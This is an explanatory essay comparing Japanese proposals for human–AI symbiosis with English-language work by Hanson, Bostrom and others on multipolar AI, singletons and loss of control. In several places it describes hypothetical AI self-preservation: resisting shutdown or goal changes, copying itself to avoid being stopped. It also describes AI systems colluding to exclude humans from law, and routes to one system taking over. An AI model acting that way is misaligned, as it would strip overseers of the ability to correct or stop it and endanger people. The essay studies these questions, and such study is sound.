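# Japanese proposals for symbiosis with AI compared with English-language work on multipolar and cooperative AI

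## What is compared, and how borrowing can be told from independent origin

Since about 2015 a small group of Japanese researchers, mainly Hiroshi Yamakawa and Koichi Takahashi, has described futures in which people live among many autonomous artificial intelligence (AI) systems, some far more capable than any human. Since about 2023 Yamakawa has assumed that people will not be able to control the strongest of these systems, and has asked how humanity could survive and do well anyway.

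In June 2025 Yamakawa presented the idea publicly in *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), a one-sentence statement, open for signature, that supports people and AI systems living together and protecting each other's well-being. The announcement contrasts this approach with the "guardrails" and "alignment" that dominate Western discussion of AI safety, and traces this approach to a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots and other non-human beings as companions.

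English-language writers had described worlds of many AI systems long before the Japanese proposals. The economist Robin Hanson has written about economies of competing machine minds since 1994. In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, modelled advanced AI as a large collection of bounded services. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued since 2020 that many interacting systems could do serious harm that none of their makers intends. Research on cooperative AI, which also took shape in 2020, concerns how AI systems and people can find and keep to mutually beneficial arrangements. The Japanese authors may have moved away from the control-centred approach in their own way, independently arrived at ideas others had already reached, or reworked ideas that were in circulation.

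### The authors and their organisations

Yamakawa is an engineer with an interest in the brain. He received his doctorate from the University of Tokyo in 1992, worked at Fujitsu's laboratories, and from 2014 to 2019 directed an AI laboratory he founded at the Japanese company Dwango. He chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit he co-founded in 2015. Arakawa and Yamakawa (2016) explained in *The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative* that the non-profit supports research towards AI with human-like abilities by studying the architecture of the entire brain.

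Takahashi holds posts at Keio University and at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, and works on computational biology and on robots that carry out experiments. Takahashi also chairs the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a non-profit that does research, runs study groups and tries to make AI safety a normal topic in Japan. Yamakawa is one of its directors. According to *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* (Yamakawa, 2026), the network has had a chapter on symbiosis since January 2026, and Yamakawa chairs it.

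### Control, and why it might fail

Control-centred alignment seeks safety by keeping AI systems obedient to human aims and open to human correction. Yamakawa (2024) criticises this kind of alignment in *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"), where he objects that current alignment research presupposes controlling superintelligence as a mere tool. He suggests "mutual alignment", in which each side recognises the other's dignity and both adjust.

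The description fits some English-language work better than the rest. In the conference forum talk *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Takahashi (2024) quoted two definitions of alignment. The first, from a report for the British government, requires a system's goals and behaviour to match its developer's values and intentions. The second, from the researcher Tan Zhi Xuan, requires autonomous systems to act robustly in our collective interests and does not include obedience. A Japanese proposal can therefore depart from control-centred alignment and still closely resemble English-language work. Takahashi's organisation does not reject control either. The same talk presented the control of more capable future AI and the pursuit of a harmonious society of people and AI systems as parts of one field.

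Much of the vocabulary on both sides comes from *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014). Bostrom asked whether people could arrange the starting conditions of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves itself, so as to survive it. The book defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outdoes people in virtually all domains of interest. It also allows for a collective kind, so a society of AI systems can count. Its chapter on control divides the possible methods into those that limit what the machine can do, for instance by confining it, and those that shape its goals.

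Bostrom doubted that control would come easily because of two theses he had already set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine could have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means. The sand-counter will get more counting done if it still exists next year, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, even if it places no value on its own existence. It will also count more if it keeps its current goal, so it has a reason to stop people from changing that goal. Openness to correction means accepting both shutdown and new goals, and a machine with almost any goal has some reason to resist both.

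Besides survival and fixed goals, the usual list includes self-improvement and acquiring resources, according to the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who used decision theory to examine whether the thesis is true. He notes that Bostrom took convergence as grounds for expecting catastrophe by default. The thesis itself is weaker, since it concerns what many agents are likely to do, and Bostrom allowed for exceptions. One exception matters a good deal when there is more than one agent. An AI system that wants others to trust it in a bargain might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let the others check that it has this goal.

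### One power or several

In common use, a singleton is a single agent or organisation that no rival can check. AI could produce one if a project gained a large enough lead to keep everyone else from catching up, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term more broadly, as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its territory, such as taxation. Both a world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would qualify.

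A group of many independent agents might also be a singleton. Bostrom imagined a moral code under which agents favour others who follow it. Once enough agents have joined and can monitor one another, the holdouts do better by joining too, and the code spreads to everyone. If it is prescriptive enough to coordinate action across the whole world, the result is a singleton. This complicates the comparison, because Yamakawa wants AI systems to develop shared ethical principles and to act as an "immune system" that protects a society of diverse intelligences. If such an arrangement worked very well, it might be a singleton in Bostrom's sense despite containing many agents.

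Bostrom saw a case for singletons because they could end arms races and steer evolution away from outcomes that nobody wants. But if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation does too, because no rival state could overtake it and people would have nowhere to emigrate. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

A multipolar scenario is a future in which several powerful AI systems or their owners coexist and none dominates. It may come about by itself, or because people choose it for safety. Bostrom gave it one of his book's fifteen chapters. *Superintelligence 17*, a guide written in January 2015 for an online reading group, summarises the first part of that chapter, which is mostly economics. If cheap machine substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light and property rights are secure, human wages fall to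 about the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a person needs to live. Capital then earns all the income, so people who own capital become very rich and everyone else depends on charity or redistribution. If each new digital mind can draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers grow until the resources run short. All of this could happen without a hostile machine, and keeping each system obedient to its owner would not obviously prevent it.

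### Three possible origins

The origin of a body of ideas is classified here by whether its authors started from other people's work and whether they reached different ideas. In an independent departure, they started separately and reached different ideas. In convergence, they also started separately but reached ideas that others hold. In adaptation, they started from existing ideas and reworked them, sometimes so thoroughly that the result is new. Five kinds of evidence help distinguish these cases.

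| Evidence | Favours independent departure | Favours convergence | Favours adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of first statement | Japanese version appears before English work could have reached its author | Both versions appear at about the same time, or the Japanese one first | English version appears years earlier |
| Works cited | Early papers build on other fields or on Japanese work | Early papers omit the similar English work; later ones mention it | Early papers cite the English work where they use the idea |
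| Personal contact | None before the first statement | None before the first statement | Meetings or joint work before the first statement |
| Shared premises | Few | Different premises, similar conclusions | Same premises, often in the same terms |
| Content found nowhere else | In the central claims | In the route more than in the conclusions | In additions to a borrowed core |

Dates are the firmest evidence, since nobody can borrow from a paper that does not exist yet. Contacts between researchers show little unless they can be dated. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy was among the manifesto's first signatories, but a signature in 2025 cannot explain what Yamakawa thought eight years earlier. More useful evidence comes from April 2017, when members of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, interviewed Yamakawa.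 The institute's *Understanding Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) records him describing a future society of enhanced humans and many public AI systems. By then he was in touch with English-language safety circles, and he already had his own picture of the future.

Citations call for more caution, because a missing one does not prove independence. People pick up ideas from talks, translations and conversation, and a one-sentence manifesto has no room for references. People also learn one writer's ideas by reading another. The reading-group guide calls Hanson perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely, and warns readers that the week's discussion of Bostrom will be "fairly Robin Hanson themed". Someone who had read only Bostrom's chapter could learn much of Hanson's economics and have no reason to cite Hanson.

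A citation can also suggest more borrowing than it proves. *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (Yamakawa, 2024) cites Bostrom's book for the danger that superintelligence could devastate humanity. This is good evidence of where Yamakawa found support for his account of the danger, but little evidence of where he found his answer to it.

Language gives some support to the idea that the Japanese proposals arose independently. Yamakawa listed the fact that discussion takes place mainly in English as one reason Japan tends to be passive about existential risk from AI. Language is a weak argument for the independence of his own work, given the interview and the works he cites, but a more plausible one for Japanese researchers in general.

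Two similar ideas may also have a common source, with no borrowing between their authors. The obvious candidate is instrumental convergence, whose underlying idea Bostrom credited to papers that the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro published in 2008. *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (Yamakawa, 2025) starts from the same idea, the risk that advanced AI will acquire self-preservation as a sub-goal and escape human control. Anyone who accepts this and then imagines many such systems will soon ask how they might restrain or bargain with one another. If Yamakawa and an English-language author both reach that question, the resemblance is mainly evidence that they had the same starting point. Ideas may also have come from Hanson and Drexler through Bostrom's short paper on the singleton, which cites both.

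The manifesto's appeal to Japanese culture is in effect a claim that its ideas arose independently, which is harder to test than a date. The appeal predates 2025. Yamakawa made a similar point to the Future of Life Institute in 2017, when he cited the belief that spirits dwell in all things and robot characters such as Astro Boy, who live alongside humans in Japanese animation. But in his comment on Japanese passivity, he blamed much the same influences, polytheism and AI-friendly animation, for leading people to underestimate the risk. A tradition that can encourage both complacency and a programme for surviving the loss of control does not explain the programme by itself. Culture would be stronger evidence of independent origin if a particular claim in the Japanese work depended on it and was absent from the English literature.

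Each part of an argument for symbiosis can have a different origin. Such an argument has premises (AI systems will seek to preserve themselves), a diagnosis (people will not be able to control them) and a remedy (symbiosis), and an author may have borrowed some of these and not others. In 2017 Yamakawa already described people and AI systems as members of one ecosystem, but he expected humans to control its basic directions. By 2024 he assumed that humanity cannot control superintelligence as it wishes, while granting that someone might yet find a way. This loss of control is now his main argument for coexistence, but he had the idea of coexistence first. He could have borrowed the diagnosis to support a remedy he already had, so evidence that he took the danger from Bostrom would not establish where he got the idea of coexistence.

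## Hanson's economy of competing machine minds, 1994 to the present

Twenty years before Bostrom wrote about machine substitutes for workers, Hanson (1994) asked in *If Uploads Come First* what would happen to wages, wealth and politics if people could copy minds as easily as they copy software. Hanson teaches at George Mason University, has degrees in physics and philosophy, and worked for nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He suspected that designing an intelligent machine from scratch would be among the hardest tasks people ever attempted, and that they might copy a brain first.

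An upload, or "em" (short for emulation), the term Hanson later preferred, is a computer model of a particular person's brain. To make one, engineers would need a good model of how each small unit of the brain, such as a synapse or a cell, responds to its neighbours. They would then scan a brain, record every unit and connection, and run the result on a computer. They would not need to know how the whole brain produces thought, just as programmers can move software to a new kind of machine without knowing how the software works, provided they understand its programming language.

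### Copying and wages

An upload's copies need no childhood or schooling, so they can start work at once. Hanson imagined someone offering to pay for a copy of an uploaded contract lawyer. The lawyer may well accept if she thinks the copy would earn enough to make its life worth living. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, the copy could even borrow the price of its own brain and body and repay the loan from its wages. She therefore has reason to keep agreeing to copies until the wage for contract lawyers falls to the lowest she would accept. A few such lawyers are enough to lower the wage for all contract lawyers, since copies of one person could fill much of the profession. Wages fall more slowly in a trade that no upload knows yet, because someone first has to pay for the training.

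The minimum would fall too, because each round of copying favours people who value life even when it is hard or short, and lenders would seek them out as the likeliest to repay. But Hanson did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible, because in the long run selection favours whatever earns the most money for further copies. Uploads would therefore keep the comforts that make them more productive and give up the rest. Those that made copies merely because they liked having them around would multiply for a while and then lose out.

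Hanson returned to the scenario at book length in *The Age of Em* (2016), where an employer trains one em and copies it a million times to create a workforce. The world economy might then double every few weeks. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), an interview about the book, he said that most ems would be copies of the best few hundred humans and that they would typically run at 1,000 times human speed. Their wages would barely cover the cost of existing. Most would be short-lived copies that do a few hours' work and then end or retire. The era might last only a year or two of ordinary time, and Hanson did not claim to know what would come after it.

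Ordinary people would all have to retire quickly. Machines very unlike people might leave many jobs that people still did better, but ems resemble people so closely that if they were much better at any job, they would probably be better at nearly all of them.

### Living on capital

People's fortunes in this model depend on the capital they own, as in Bostrom's later account. Someone with shares in the firms that lend to uploads could stop working and still get richer every year.

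People as a group can grow richer even as their share of wealth shrinks. Suppose people own everything at the start and total wealth grows in step with the economy. If the economy doubles *n* times and the human share of wealth falls to *s*, human wealth becomes *s* × 2ⁿ times what it was. With a doubling every three weeks, ten doublings take about seven months and make the economy 1,024 times larger. If the human share has meanwhile dropped from 100% to 1%, people own about ten times as much as before. They would be worse off as a group only if their share had dropped below roughly 0.1%.

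The phrase "as a group" obscures the people who own nothing but their ability to work. In 1994 Hanson advised people to spread their savings and, if they could, to exchange part of their future wages for other assets. In 2016 he said that everyone should have assets or insurance. If voters insisted on help for the losers, he preferred taxing uploads to banning them. He noted, however, that if each copy is counted as a person, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

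The calculation also assumes that property rights hold. A claim to 1% of an enormous economy is worth nothing if the ems who run the economy refuse to honour it. The economist Bryan Caplan objected to Hanson's description of humans as "marginalized". He wrote on Econlib in 2016 that the word would hardly fit foragers and subsistence farmers if they owned 90% of today's financial assets and housing, even if none of them ever ran a company. Caplan's argument holds as long as the law protects owners who have no other source of power.

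### Could one system outrun the rest?

Nobody could enforce property rights against a single AI system that had outgrown all the others. Hanson argued about this possibility with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a live debate from 2011. Yudkowsky thought that an AI system might "foom", meaning that it would improve itself so quickly that within weeks or even hours it was far beyond anything else in the world. He added that his argument would still hold if the process took two years.

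Hanson asked why a self-improving AI system should succeed where self-improving teams had not. The best historical match he could find was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the first mouse in 1968 and meant to use its tools to build better tools. Engelbart had unusual foresight, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. Yudkowsky replied that the feedback had been too weak. If a team makes a tool 50% better and that tool accounts for 5% of the team's performance, the team improves by 2.5%, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half, the team improves by 25% and has a much better chance. Engelbart could speed up copying and pasting but could not rewrite the parts of the brain that come up with good arguments, whereas an AI system could rewrite the equivalent parts of itself.

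Yudkowsky also noted that a human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, yet humans can do vastly more. Improvements in the design of minds therefore seem to bring disproportionately large gains in ability at around this level. Minds could also be far more capable than ours, since neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors.

Hanson read the same evidence differently, arguing that humans pulled ahead because language let them accumulate knowledge that had previously died with its owner, which required no great advance in brain design. He expected AI systems to improve in a similar way, mainly by gathering many small, reusable pieces of knowledge and skill, which he called content. Because content leaks and developers buy and share it, the whole industry could grow very fast without one project leaving the others behind. To take over rapidly, one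 project would have to make a long run of powerful discoveries about architecture, the overall design of a mind. Even twenty such discoveries, each doubling the system's power, would multiply it only about a million times, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough to take over the world.

Hanson estimated a chance of under 1% that an AI system people had programmed directly would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%, so they disagreed less than the tone of the debate suggests. Hanson approved of Yudkowsky's work on the danger and objected only that if too many people overrated it, they would neglect other futures that mattered.

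Hanson's historical evidence was the arrival of humans, farming and industry, the three times when growth had sped up sharply and lastingly. The gains had spread more evenly each time. Three cases are few, and Hanson himself called them a weak guide. They are also less reassuring for people than for AI developers, because farmers as a group displaced hunters even though no single farmer took control of the world. Yudkowsky made a similar point to Hanson, saying it is much easier to argue that AI systems will not outrun each other than that they will not collectively outrun people.

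### Law in place of shared values

Hanson argued that people could live safely among far more capable beings if everyone kept the same law. *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) compares choosing what future robots should be like to choosing a country to retire in. A sensible retiree looks for good prices, people they already know and like, and safety from theft and violence, and does not much care how the inhabitants answer surveys about their values. Hanson wrote that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be able and law-abiding, because such robots make good trading partners. Once robots are far more capable, he argued, people will have little to sell and will depend on the robots' respect for property.

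The robots would have selfish reasons not to rob people. Powerful agents with different aims compete for the same resources, and fighting destroys those resources, so the agents need property rights and an accepted way to settle disputes. If they robbed people, each robot would learn that ownership was no longer secure and that it might be the next victim. Hanson had made this argument about uploads in 1994. He wrote that short people do not rise up one night and kill all the tall people because they know that blond people might be next. In a footnote, he extended the point to any AI system capable of wanting to revolt.

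None of this requires the powerful agents to care about people, or people to be able to overrule them, but it still leaves people much to do beforehand. In the 2008 debate Hanson expected developers to benefit from their AI systems by controlling them directly, through property law, or by giving them cooperative values. He also wanted developers to show, perhaps by buying insurance, that they could pay for any harm their systems did, as the owner of a dangerous dog should. He proposed law as a safeguard that might still work after people lost control, and he was content for them to use control while they had it.

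One reader of the 2009 post reasonably asked why, if engineers can make robots value obedience to the law, they should not give them other good values as well. Trade gets people only what they can pay for, and an AI system that cared about them would do more. Hanson's preference for law makes most sense if law-abiding behaviour is much easier to produce than benevolence. His argument about self-interest, if it is sound, gives a reason to think so.

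Yudkowsky had already attacked it in 2008. He wrote that AI systems could keep law among themselves but exclude people from it, since people would be slow, defenceless and of no use to them. Hanson replied that the systems would depend on their institutions to keep the peace with one another, and that it would be hard to organise the extermination of one group of owners without damaging the institutions that protect the rest. Yudkowsky countered that humans need elaborate institutions partly because they cannot watch everyone who might betray them, whereas an AI system might monitor all its investments at once and read the source code of its advisers. He argued that agents able to inspect each other's minds could agree to rob people and trust one another to rob no one else.

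The objection has some historical support. European settlers in North America enforced property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there, and slaveholders had courts and contracts. A legal system can survive excluding a whole group if everyone it protects can see who is excluded and feels sure of not joining them. Nobody could feel sure if the line were drawn between short and tall people, because that line is blurred, but the line between biological people and software is much clearer.

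Hanson gave a partial answer in his 1994 paper. He observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and concluded that the best way to keep the peace was to let uploads live, work and trade with ordinary people. But in his later book, *The Age of Em*, people live far from the em cities and have no jobs in them, which is dangerous by his own test.

In another post, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan argued that if ems are psychologically like humans, they will soon develop a separate identity, and even a small risk of conflict in each em generation adds up to a very high risk within one human lifetime. At 1,000 times human speed, a calendar year contains forty em generations of 25 years each. If each generation has a 1% chance of conflict with humans, the chance is about one in three over one year and more than half over two.

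Hanson has a better reply to this for ems than for other kinds of AI. Ems also eventually retire, to slower speeds, after perhaps a century of subjective working life. If retired ems live on savings, a precedent for robbing the retired would threaten them too, and every working em could expect to retire one day. An AI system that never retires doesn't have this reason to protect pensioners.

Hanson also did not think the law would protect every fortune. He told Yudkowsky that future agents would not enforce a system that gave most of the world's income to a few "ancients", but that they would probably enforce limited rights, to land or sunlight for example, to keep the peace among themselves. A tiny fraction of such a large income would be plenty to live on. This is closer to the 1% in the calculation above than to Caplan's picture of humans with most of the wealth.

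Hanson's argument is relevant to the origin of the Japanese work because he published it two decades before the first Japanese proposals of 2015. He suggested that AI systems might keep the peace for their own reasons, and that this peace might also protect people. Yamakawa has also cited Hanson.

### Agents and descendants

People will employ AI systems before they retire among them. Economists use the term "principal-agent problem" for the difficulty of getting good work from someone who knows more than you do and wants something else. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a future in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, until nobody can correct the systems. Hanson replied that this was a principal-agent problem on a huge scale, and that he knew of nothing in economic research on such problems to suggest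 that more capable agents leave their employers ruinously worse off. Such agents can extract extra pay, but the employer normally still gains from their ability.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the principal-agent literature in 2020 and found it less conclusive than Hanson had hoped. Economists had rarely modelled agents much more intelligent than their employers, and their models usually assumed enforceable contracts. Hanson's reassurance about AI employees therefore depends, like his reassurance about retirement, on a legal order that still binds the stronger party.

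Since 2023 Hanson has focused more on whether people should mind being overtaken at all. In *AI Is Like Our Descendants* (Hanson, 2024), he observed that evolution has given creatures two main ways of relating to others, and he urged people to see advanced AI less as a rival than as offspring. He had already made this comparison in 1994, when he answered the fear that uploads might seize power by asking what would happen if our children took over and refused to pay for Social Security. He had also long accepted that later minds would have different values. When Yudkowsky asked him for an example in 2008, he suggested ems that are only mildly upset at dying because other recent copies of them live on, and said this did not seem terrible to him.

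The comparison between AIs and children is easiest to accept for ems, which begin with a particular person's memories and character. For other AI systems, it depends on how much they inherit from the people who make them, and some parents would accept far less difference in their children than Hanson does. The comparison also does little for the security of people alive at the time, since parents can welcome children who think differently and still want a guarantee that those children will not take their house.

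Hanson suspects that much of the fear of AI comes from "othering", treating a group as alien and threatening because it is different. His best single explanation for why people disagree so much about the danger of AI is that some "other" the machines more. This may explain some of the disagreement, but it does not rebut Yudkowsky's or Caplan's arguments. Caplan worries that ems would resemble humans closely enough to do what human groups have often done to one another.

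Hanson has kept to this view. In September 2026 he published "Don't Other AIs" on his blog, Overcoming Bias. It was the only one of a dozen posts between mid-September and late October to mention AI in its title. Most of the others were about morality and what he calls cultural drift, in which societies keep changing their values and customs without the feedback that would weed out harmful changes. In those posts he warned that civilisations may go on rising and falling indefinitely unless people find a way to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. The same concern shapes what he wants from whatever comes after humanity, as the title of his interview with Faggella, *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, indicates.

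## The first Japanese proposals for a society of AI agents, 2015–2019

Hanson relied mostly on the machines' own interest in keeping the peace. The first Japanese proposals gave people a larger role. In July 2015 Yamakawa wrote a short note about a desirable future, which he called an "ecosystem of shared intelligent agents", or EcSIA. The note appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Full Transcript* (2017) of an interview he gave in April 2017.

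The note, only a few sentences long, describes an ecosystem of augmented humans and various public AI systems under the purview of a superintelligence. This society balances the happiness of all humans against the survival of humankind. The ecosystem is too vast and complex for anyone to understand completely, but people can control its basic directions and need to make sure that everyone gets a proper share of the wealth it produces.

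In another mid-2015 interview, *When artificial intelligence surpasses humanity, what will happen?*, Yamakawa told Dentsu-ho, a publication of the advertising company Dentsu, why happiness can compete with survival. People may be happier if they are much alike and live in harmony, he said, but a uniform group dies out more easily. A diverse group is more likely to survive, but some of its members must live differently from everyone around them, which is often hard. He wanted any advanced AI, and any community of AI systems, to hold both happiness and survival as its highest goals, and he hoped it would help settle the trade-off.

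The note does not explain how the superintelligence relates to the people who set the direction. They might steer the ecosystem roughly as a government steers an economy, by choosing a few broad aims and changing course when the results disappoint. This works only as long as the system accepts the changes. If the superintelligence could enforce its decisions on every member, it would be a singleton with the ecosystem under its control.

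Yamakawa told Dentsu-ho that the first human-level AI would resemble a human brain if his own brain-based approach succeeded. But if that AI designed its successors, they might not resemble a brain, and they could multiply beyond human control. He also repeated Omohundro's warning that a machine whose only goal was to win at chess might copy itself to other computers so that nobody could stop it. Like Bostrom, he concluded from this that researchers should work out how to control AI before it surpasses people.

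### A growing number of actors who could destroy humanity

In 2017 Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that the biggest problem was the rising number of decision-makers able to cause human extinction. In his analogy, people who fight with bamboo spears in a large field have almost no chance of wiping out everyone, but if the same people stand in a small room and each holds a bomb, any one of them can do it. Ten people in the room could watch one another and build trust, but ten billion could not. Technology also improves defences, but Yamakawa thought that defences tend to follow the weapons they are meant to stop, so there would be periods when attackers had the advantage. AI adds to the danger by helping more people make such weapons, and AI systems may become decision-makers themselves.

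Relying on law, as Hanson does, offers little protection against this danger. Property law still works when a fair number of people steal, because most people gain by obeying it and can punish the rest. But if every member of a society could destroy all of it, a single member who did not care about punishment would be enough to end it.

Yamakawa suggested that one could calculate humanity's "half-life", the time after which it has only an even chance of still existing. He imagined 10 million people, each with a big red button, and said that the result would depend on what share of them wanted to press it. He gave no figure for this. Suppose that each person has a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing the button in any given year, and that they all decide independently. The chance that at least one of them presses it within a year is then

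1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁷) ≈ 10⁷ × 10⁻⁹ = 1%.

The chance that humanity survives for *t* years is about 0.99ᵗ, which falls to one half after about 69 years.

Even though these people are extraordinarily restrained, humanity's half-life is 69 years, no longer than a human lifetime. With 100 million of them, it would be about seven years, and with ten billion, about 25 days. If their number started at 10 million and doubled every decade, humanity's chance of survival would fall to one half after about 25 years. Defence matters as much as numbers in this model. If other people stopped nine out of ten attempts, the half-life would rise from 69 years to nearly 700.

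Yamakawa raised the same complication, that others might try to stop someone from pressing the button, and he was not sure the calculation had much value. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion chance, and if the true chance were ten times higher, the half-life would be about ten times shorter. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, especially for AI systems. A million copies of one program would probably share the same flaws, so they would tend to be either all safe or all dangerous. Their number would then matter less than the chance that their shared design is dangerous.

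His fear of too many decision-makers partly conflicts with his support for diversity. He told the Future of Life Institute that new combinations of people and AI would improve the odds of survival, since nobody can know in advance which ways of living will last. But each new kind of powerful agent also adds a decision-maker that might use a weapon capable of destroying humanity. He proposed to reduce this risk partly by spreading humanity through space, so that no weapon could reach all of it. He would even count it as a success if intelligence survived in some other form, such as AI, a position close to Hanson's view of AI systems as descendants.

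He also proposed oversight, expecting AI systems to monitor other AI systems and the United Nations, governments and companies to control AI as a whole. At a Japanese communications ministry forum in March 2017, he suggested a network kill switch as one way to limit the autonomy of AI running in the cloud.

People would not have long to get such controls working. Yamakawa's organisation aimed for human-level AI by about 2030. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expected AI to take another 16 years to go from equalling one person to equalling all of humanity, but Yamakawa thought it might take only days or months, unless something like an electricity shortage slowed it down. His view of how fast AI would advance was much closer to Yudkowsky's than to Hanson's.

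Living with networks of AI systems was by then an official theme in Japan. *AI Networking & Wisdom Network Society* (Hamada, 2017) presented an idea from a June 2016 report, a human-centred society whose members live "symbiotically" with networked AI. In his own slides for the ministry, Makoto Nagao, an emeritus professor at Kyoto University, raised the harder question of what to do when AI systems with different or competing purposes conflict. He warned that powerful AI systems might sweep the world if this went badly.

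### Takahashi's four scenarios

Yamakawa had put a superintelligence above his ecosystem. His colleague Takahashi (2018) examined whether any one system could get that far ahead. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, presented at the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, describes four possible futures that differ in what, if anything, stops AI systems from improving.

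| Scenario | What holds AI systems back | Could a singleton arise? |
|---|---|---|
| Upper-bound | Systems that people design never learn to operate without human instructions | No |
| Ecosystem | Technical limits stop every system short of a decisive strategic advantage | No |
| Multipolar | Treaties, politics or rivalry between agents | Yes, if the balance of power shifts |
| Singleton | Nothing, until one system dominates | Yes |

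Takahashi defined a decisive strategic advantage more strictly than Bostrom did. Under his definition, an agent has one only if it can effectively counter every possible move by its opponents. This makes a singleton harder to achieve, although an agent might do enormous damage long before it met the definition.

In the English translation, Takahashi (2023) lists the assumptions behind the scenarios: given enough resources, somebody will develop any technology that physics permits if it pays; inventions eventually spread; and temporary imbalances of power even out. The last two assumptions favour a world of many agents from the start. Hanson had argued for something similar in 2008, on the grounds that developers buy, share and leak what they learn.

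The multipolar and ecosystem scenarios can look the same from outside, since both contain many agents and no ruler. In the multipolar scenario, a singleton is technically possible and only treaties or rivalry prevent it, so terrorism or a change in the balance of power could still produce one. In the ecosystem scenario, no agent could become a singleton even if every treaty collapsed. Takahashi granted that the distinction is subtle. If the members of the ecosystem are superintelligent, the two scenarios differ only in whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible.

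He described the agents of the ecosystem as interdependent and "practically unstoppable". He compared them to the internet and the power grid, which nobody can shut down today because so much human activity relies on them. If the agents or their connections are complex enough, nobody will be able to predict the behaviour of the whole ecosystem.

Nobody can switch off Takahashi's ecosystem, even if every agent in it is perfectly docile, whereas Bostrom's sand-counter resists shutdown so that it can keep counting. The loss of control in Takahashi's ecosystem is also milder, at least at first. People might still correct or replace individual agents while relying on the rest, provided that those agents do not resist, just as a government that can't do without a power grid can still replace a power station and set safety rules.

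### Limits on getting ahead

Takahashi identified six constraints that could determine which scenario occurs. The first is on autonomy, the ability to cope with a wide range of situations without instructions. He took the human brain as evidence that autonomy is physically possible, but in 2018 nobody knew what it would cost to build.

The second constraint is on an agent's ability to improve its own structure, which depends largely on whether that structure divides into nearly separate modules. Suppose an agent has ten modules, with ten possible designs each. If the modules work independently, the agent can find the best overall design by testing 100 module designs. If every module affects all the others, it may have to search ten billion combinations. Nobody had shown that a system with human-level abilities could be built from nearly separate modules.

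The third limit is energy. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, which is called the Landauer limit. Takahashi estimated from this that a simple arithmetic operation needs at least about 10⁻¹⁸ joules. By his figures, the brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on about 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. A machine could therefore be considerably more efficient than a brain, but conventional computers would still need a great deal of energy to go far beyond human performance. Reversible computers, which do not erase information, could avoid the limit, though it was uncertain when they would become available.

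An agent could also improve itself by inventing better hardware, but the fourth constraint would apply. New hardware may rely on physical effects that nobody has used before, and the agent would have to test them by experiment. An experiment takes as long as the physical process under study. Simulation is often no quicker, because simulating matter in fine detail usually takes longer than the real process. A very fast agent might therefore spend much of its time waiting for results.

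The fifth constraint, on relative advantage, matters most for whether one agent can dominate. If rival agents control similar amounts of matter and energy, each gains mainly by predicting what the others will do and acting first. Prediction gets harder very quickly as the number of variables grows. If looking one step further ahead doubles the computation needed, foresight grows only with the logarithm of computing power. An agent with 1,000 times its rival's computing power then sees about ten steps further, and one with a million times as much sees about 20. Hanson had doubted that a millionfold gain in power would be enough to take over the world, and Takahashi's argument is one possible reason for that doubt.

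Takahashi wrote that many problems need polynomial or exponential computation and drew the logarithmic conclusion for both, but it follows only for exponential problems. If the work for a polynomial problem grows with the cube of its size, an agent with 1,000 times the computing power can handle a problem ten times as large, which could be a considerable advantage. A better method of prediction might also help far more than additional hardware. And an agent does not always have to foresee its rival's moves to win, since it may be able to restrict them, for instance by cutting off the rival's electricity.

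Takahashi allowed that an agent could escape this constraint if it gained a large lead by luck and used it to secure a permanent advantage before the others caught up. He called this a "frozen accident", a term from work on the history of life for a chance event whose result becomes fixed. His assumption that imbalances even out therefore holds only if they do so before the leader can exploit them.

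The sixth constraint is locality. No signal travels faster than light, so an agent spread over a large area reacts slowly if its parts must communicate before acting. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth and 133 for the round trip, while a human brain responds in about 100. A planet-sized mind that waited for all its parts to agree would react no faster than a person, however quickly each part could think. The agent could station copies of itself around the world and let them act alone, but then they might disagree. Theorems about distributed computing show that such copies cannot guarantee both a quick response and full agreement when connections fail.

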